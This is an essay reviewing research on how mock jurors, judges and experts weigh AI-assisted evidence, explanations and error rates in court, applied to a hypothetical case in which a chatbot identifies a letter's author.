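Some studies measure only trust. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a case that a court had decided with the help of AI, according to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. On a seven-point scale, confidence in the process averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 when people were told how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when they were told how it had reached its recommendation. The strongest reason for these effects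 was that an explanation made people feel respected. That is a good reason for courts to give explanations, but an explanation harms someone who wrongly lost a case if it dissuades them from appealing.

### The same conclusion from a person and from a machine

*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) compared advice from a human judge with advice from an AI. The researchers asked Japanese adults to sentence a woman who had killed her husband. Some participants read that an experienced judge favoured prison and an AI favoured a suspended sentence, and the rest read the reverse. Among the 787 people in the analysis, it made no detectable difference which of the two had recommended prison. This held even when the husband had been violent, where the researchers had expected people to side with the judge. A second experiment,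 about a man who killed his terminally ill mother, also found no preference for either adviser.

Three limitations weaken this result. The researchers excluded 948 of the 1,735 participants in the first experiment for failing an attention check. There was also no group without advice, so participants may have respected both advisers equally or ignored both. Finally, sentencing is a matter of judgement, whereas the chatbot's answer about the letters is either right or wrong.

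*Hypothetical Courtroom*, a student project, found that mock jurors' confidence in an expert fell once they learned that the expert had used AI, though any late revelation about an expert's methods might have a similar effect. *Artificial Intelligence and Jury Decision Making* (2025) proposes a closer comparison between an eyewitness, a facial recognition match and other physical evidence, but reports no results.

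Mock jurors pay attention when an AI contradicts a professional. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes an experiment in which 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and 682 read about one who missed a cancer. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

| What the mock jurors read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
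| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Siding with the AI may have been reasonable here, because the abnormality was there and the AI's success suggested that a careful doctor could have seen it. The figures on the AI's errors are more relevant to the letters. When people learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, its detection of the brain bleed no longer counted against the radiologist. The figures made less difference in the cancer case, and with about 136 people in each group, gaps of six or seven points could easily be due to chance.

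In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), lead author Michael Bernstein suggests that people often think "AI is magic" until someone tells them it makes errors. But the jurors may have used the numbers sensibly. If an AI that is wrong about only 1% of the scans it clears also missed the bleed, the bleed was probably hard to see. The experiment tested only one value of each rate, so it cannot show whether jurors reacted to the size of the number or just to the mention of error. That distinction matters a lot to the builder, because a jury should draw very different conclusions from a false match rate of 1% and one of 38%.

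Jurors' view of the human also depends on whether the human examined the evidence before seeing the AI's output. In a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty after reading the scan only once the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. A linguist who writes down her opinion before seeing the chatbot's answer might gain similar credit with a jury, and she would deserve it because the chatbot could not have influenced that opinion.

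A recent Texas trial shows how lawyers can use an expert's prompts. Victims of a factory explosion sued the manufacturer 3M, and their lawyers claimed that its expert had used ChatGPT to create more than 80% of his report. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reports that one of his prompts asked it to show how 3M was "0% at fault". The jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded $61.5 million to 24 survivors, according to the plaintiffs' law firm, Arnold & Itkin (*Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion*, 2026). Jurors need no technical knowledge to see what is wrong with such a prompt, though one verdict can't show what this jury would have done without it.

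### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from an invented chatbot that was wrong half the time. People agreed with the chatbot more often when it explained its answer, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot supplied links to sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

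An earlier stage of the research, in which 16 people used ChatGPT, suggests why sources help. Participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. Jurors in the letters case could check the claim that few people write "definately" against a source, such as a count from a large collection of letters, but no such source could show whether the misspelling caused the chatbot's answer.

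In *Critical or Compliant*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture, a short story, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour in the story was acceptable, and step-by-step reasoning for that verdict. In some versions of the reasoning, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. People reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the explanations that had none.

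A reader's silence is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is complete. If half of all explanations lack a step:

chance of a missing step when the reader reports no error = (0.5 × 0.606) ÷ (0.5 × 0.606 + 0.5 × 0.845) = 42%

The builder's problem is an omitted cause, the kind of flaw that people overlooked most often. His jurors would also be in a worse position than the participants, who could see the picture and story and knew to look for an error. The printout shows neither the detective's remark nor its effect.

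Confident wording made errors harder to spot. It cut the odds of reporting one by about 39%, so if 40% of readers noticed a flaw in a neutrally worded explanation, about 29% would notice it in a confident one. Yet people did not say they trusted the confident version more, so asking jurors whether the tone swayed them would probably not reveal the effect.

Participants who agreed with the verdict also tended to trust the system and report fewer errors. Agreement may have made them less careful, or noticing errors may have led others to disagree. If agreement does make people less careful, jurors who already suspect the builder will examine the chatbot's reasons least.

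Giving the jury the model's full reasoning trace may not help much. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), users complained that long traces were repetitive and badly organised, and said they lost track when the model corrected itself. Some searched the web to check the facts in each step. Judges normally forbid jurors to do that, so a party that wants the jury to check a trace has to present the outside facts as evidence.

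### Whether judges do better

Most research on how judges weigh algorithmic output concerns scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this work, reports that judges often override such scores, and that some judges do better than the algorithm. In one laboratory study, laypeople changed their own predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. This is some evidence against the fear that people simply obey machines. But the review covers a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, more than half of which had a serious risk of bias. Judges also see risk scores regularly and may have formed a view of them, whereas few have experience of a chatbot identifying the author of a text.

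In interviews for *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), several public defenders said that judges admitted the results of DNA mixture software because they assumed it was as reliable as traditional DNA testing. Many also thought that jurors were reluctant to question anything to do with DNA. These are the recollections of lawyers on one side, but the mistake they describe is plausible.

Legal training does not seem to help people tell genuine material from AI-generated material. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier (2026), in *The Authentication Illusion*, asked 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, to sort images, video, audio and text into the two categories. Participants did slightly worse than chance overall, and those with legal training did no better. They were most confident about the type of material they judged worst. Detecting a fake is different from weighing a genuine output, but the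 result is a reason not to treat a judge's confidence as a safeguard.

### What instructions can do

The draft note to Rule 707 suggests a limiting instruction when a jury hears an AI output without an expert, and Jurs and DeVito propose a cautionary instruction. No experiment appears to have tested either instruction. Because Jurs and DeVito would exclude neural networks, jurors would hear their instruction only about systems whose methods a judge can follow, and those are probably the systems that least need a warning.

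Research on eyewitnesses shows that a warning can make jurors too skeptical of strong evidence. Edith Greene showed people a videotaped trial with either a strong or a weak identification, and some of them also heard a standard instruction on judging eyewitness testimony. The instruction reduced guilty verdicts from 41% to 7% when the identification was strong, but they stayed at 3% when it was weak.

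gap between strong and weak evidence without the instruction = 41 − 3 = 38 points

gap with the instruction = 7 − 3 = 4 points

The instruction made jurors more sceptical, but they then judged good and bad evidence almost alike. Other experiments on the same instruction found no effect, general scepticism, or increased belief in the evidence. A warning that AI can make mistakes might likewise lead a jury to disregard a well-tested program as much as an untested chatbot.

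Telling jurors specific error rates looks more promising than giving them a general warning. *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence* gave 897 mock jurors written testimony about a fingerprint or a voice comparison, with either general instructions or instructions about error rates. Learning about errors led jurors to give less weight to the fingerprint evidence, which people had tended to believe. They were already more sceptical of the voice comparison. It is unclear whether jurors would treat a chatbot's opinion more like a fingerprint or a voice comparison, and they may disagree among themselves.

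Even a correct jury instruction can shift blame in unintended ways. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), 199 Americans divided the blame for accidents involving generative AI, such as a loss of data. A third assigned some of it to the AI system. When they then learned that the system could not legally bear fault, they often moved that share to the victim or to the person who had used the AI. The researchers also told participants about a legal rule under which a small change in fault can cause a large change in liability. This rarely changed their findings of fact, but those who did change them tended to give a new reason unrelated to the rule. People's stated reasons, like a chatbot's, can omit what influenced them, so asking jurors whether they followed an instruction would be a poor way to test the instruction.

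A better test would use four groups. Two would read about a model with a 1% false match rate and two about a model with a 38% rate, and one group in each pair would hear the instruction. A good instruction would lower belief in the 38% model much more than in the 1% model. Until someone runs such a test, the judge would do better to tell the jury what is known about this comparison, including how often the model makes false matches and what happened without the detective's remark.

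### Opposing experts and court-appointed experts

The defence could call its own expert to criticise the comparison. In 2008 Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested whether an opposing expert helped mock jurors recognise badly designed research. The opposing expert made them more sceptical of the original expert regardless of whether the research was well designed. Jurors may also rely too heavily on an expert's experience. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, summarises an experiment in which a forensic examiner's experience influenced mock jurors more than the scientific validation of the method, although it did not seem to affect their verdicts. Neither experiment involved AI.

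An opposing expert in the letters case could show the jury that the chatbot also accused five other bidders when the prompt named them as suspects. Jurors can understand that result without deciding which expert is better qualified. But a defendant without money may have no expert to run the test.

Federal Rule 706 lets a judge appoint a neutral expert. German courts routinely do this in malpractice cases, and the expert's opinion is often decisive. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked whether such experts see AI differently from jurors. They gave 1,202 American laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians a case in which a cancer patient was harmed after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on dosage. The laypeople imagined themselves as jurors and the physicians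 as medical experts. All rated, from 1 to 7, whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

When the AI advised the standard dose, the Americans rated a doctor who accepted it 5.45 on average and one who rejected it 4.74. The German physicians' ratings were 6.03 and 5.31, almost the same gap. When the AI advised an unusual dose, neither group clearly preferred accepting or rejecting it. The physicians rated accepting the unusual advice about as highly as accepting the standard advice, while the Americans rated it lower. Tacconelli and colleagues think the physicians gave the AI somewhat more weight, though doctors may also be more tolerant of unusual doses because they know these are sometimes right.

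Professional knowledge therefore does not guarantee scepticism about AI. The study measured judgements about whether a doctor had behaved reasonably, so it cannot show whether an expert would be better than a juror at recognising a wrong output. The best reason to appoint a neutral expert to test the comparison of the letters is that such an expert would have no reason to withhold the runs that identified somebody else.
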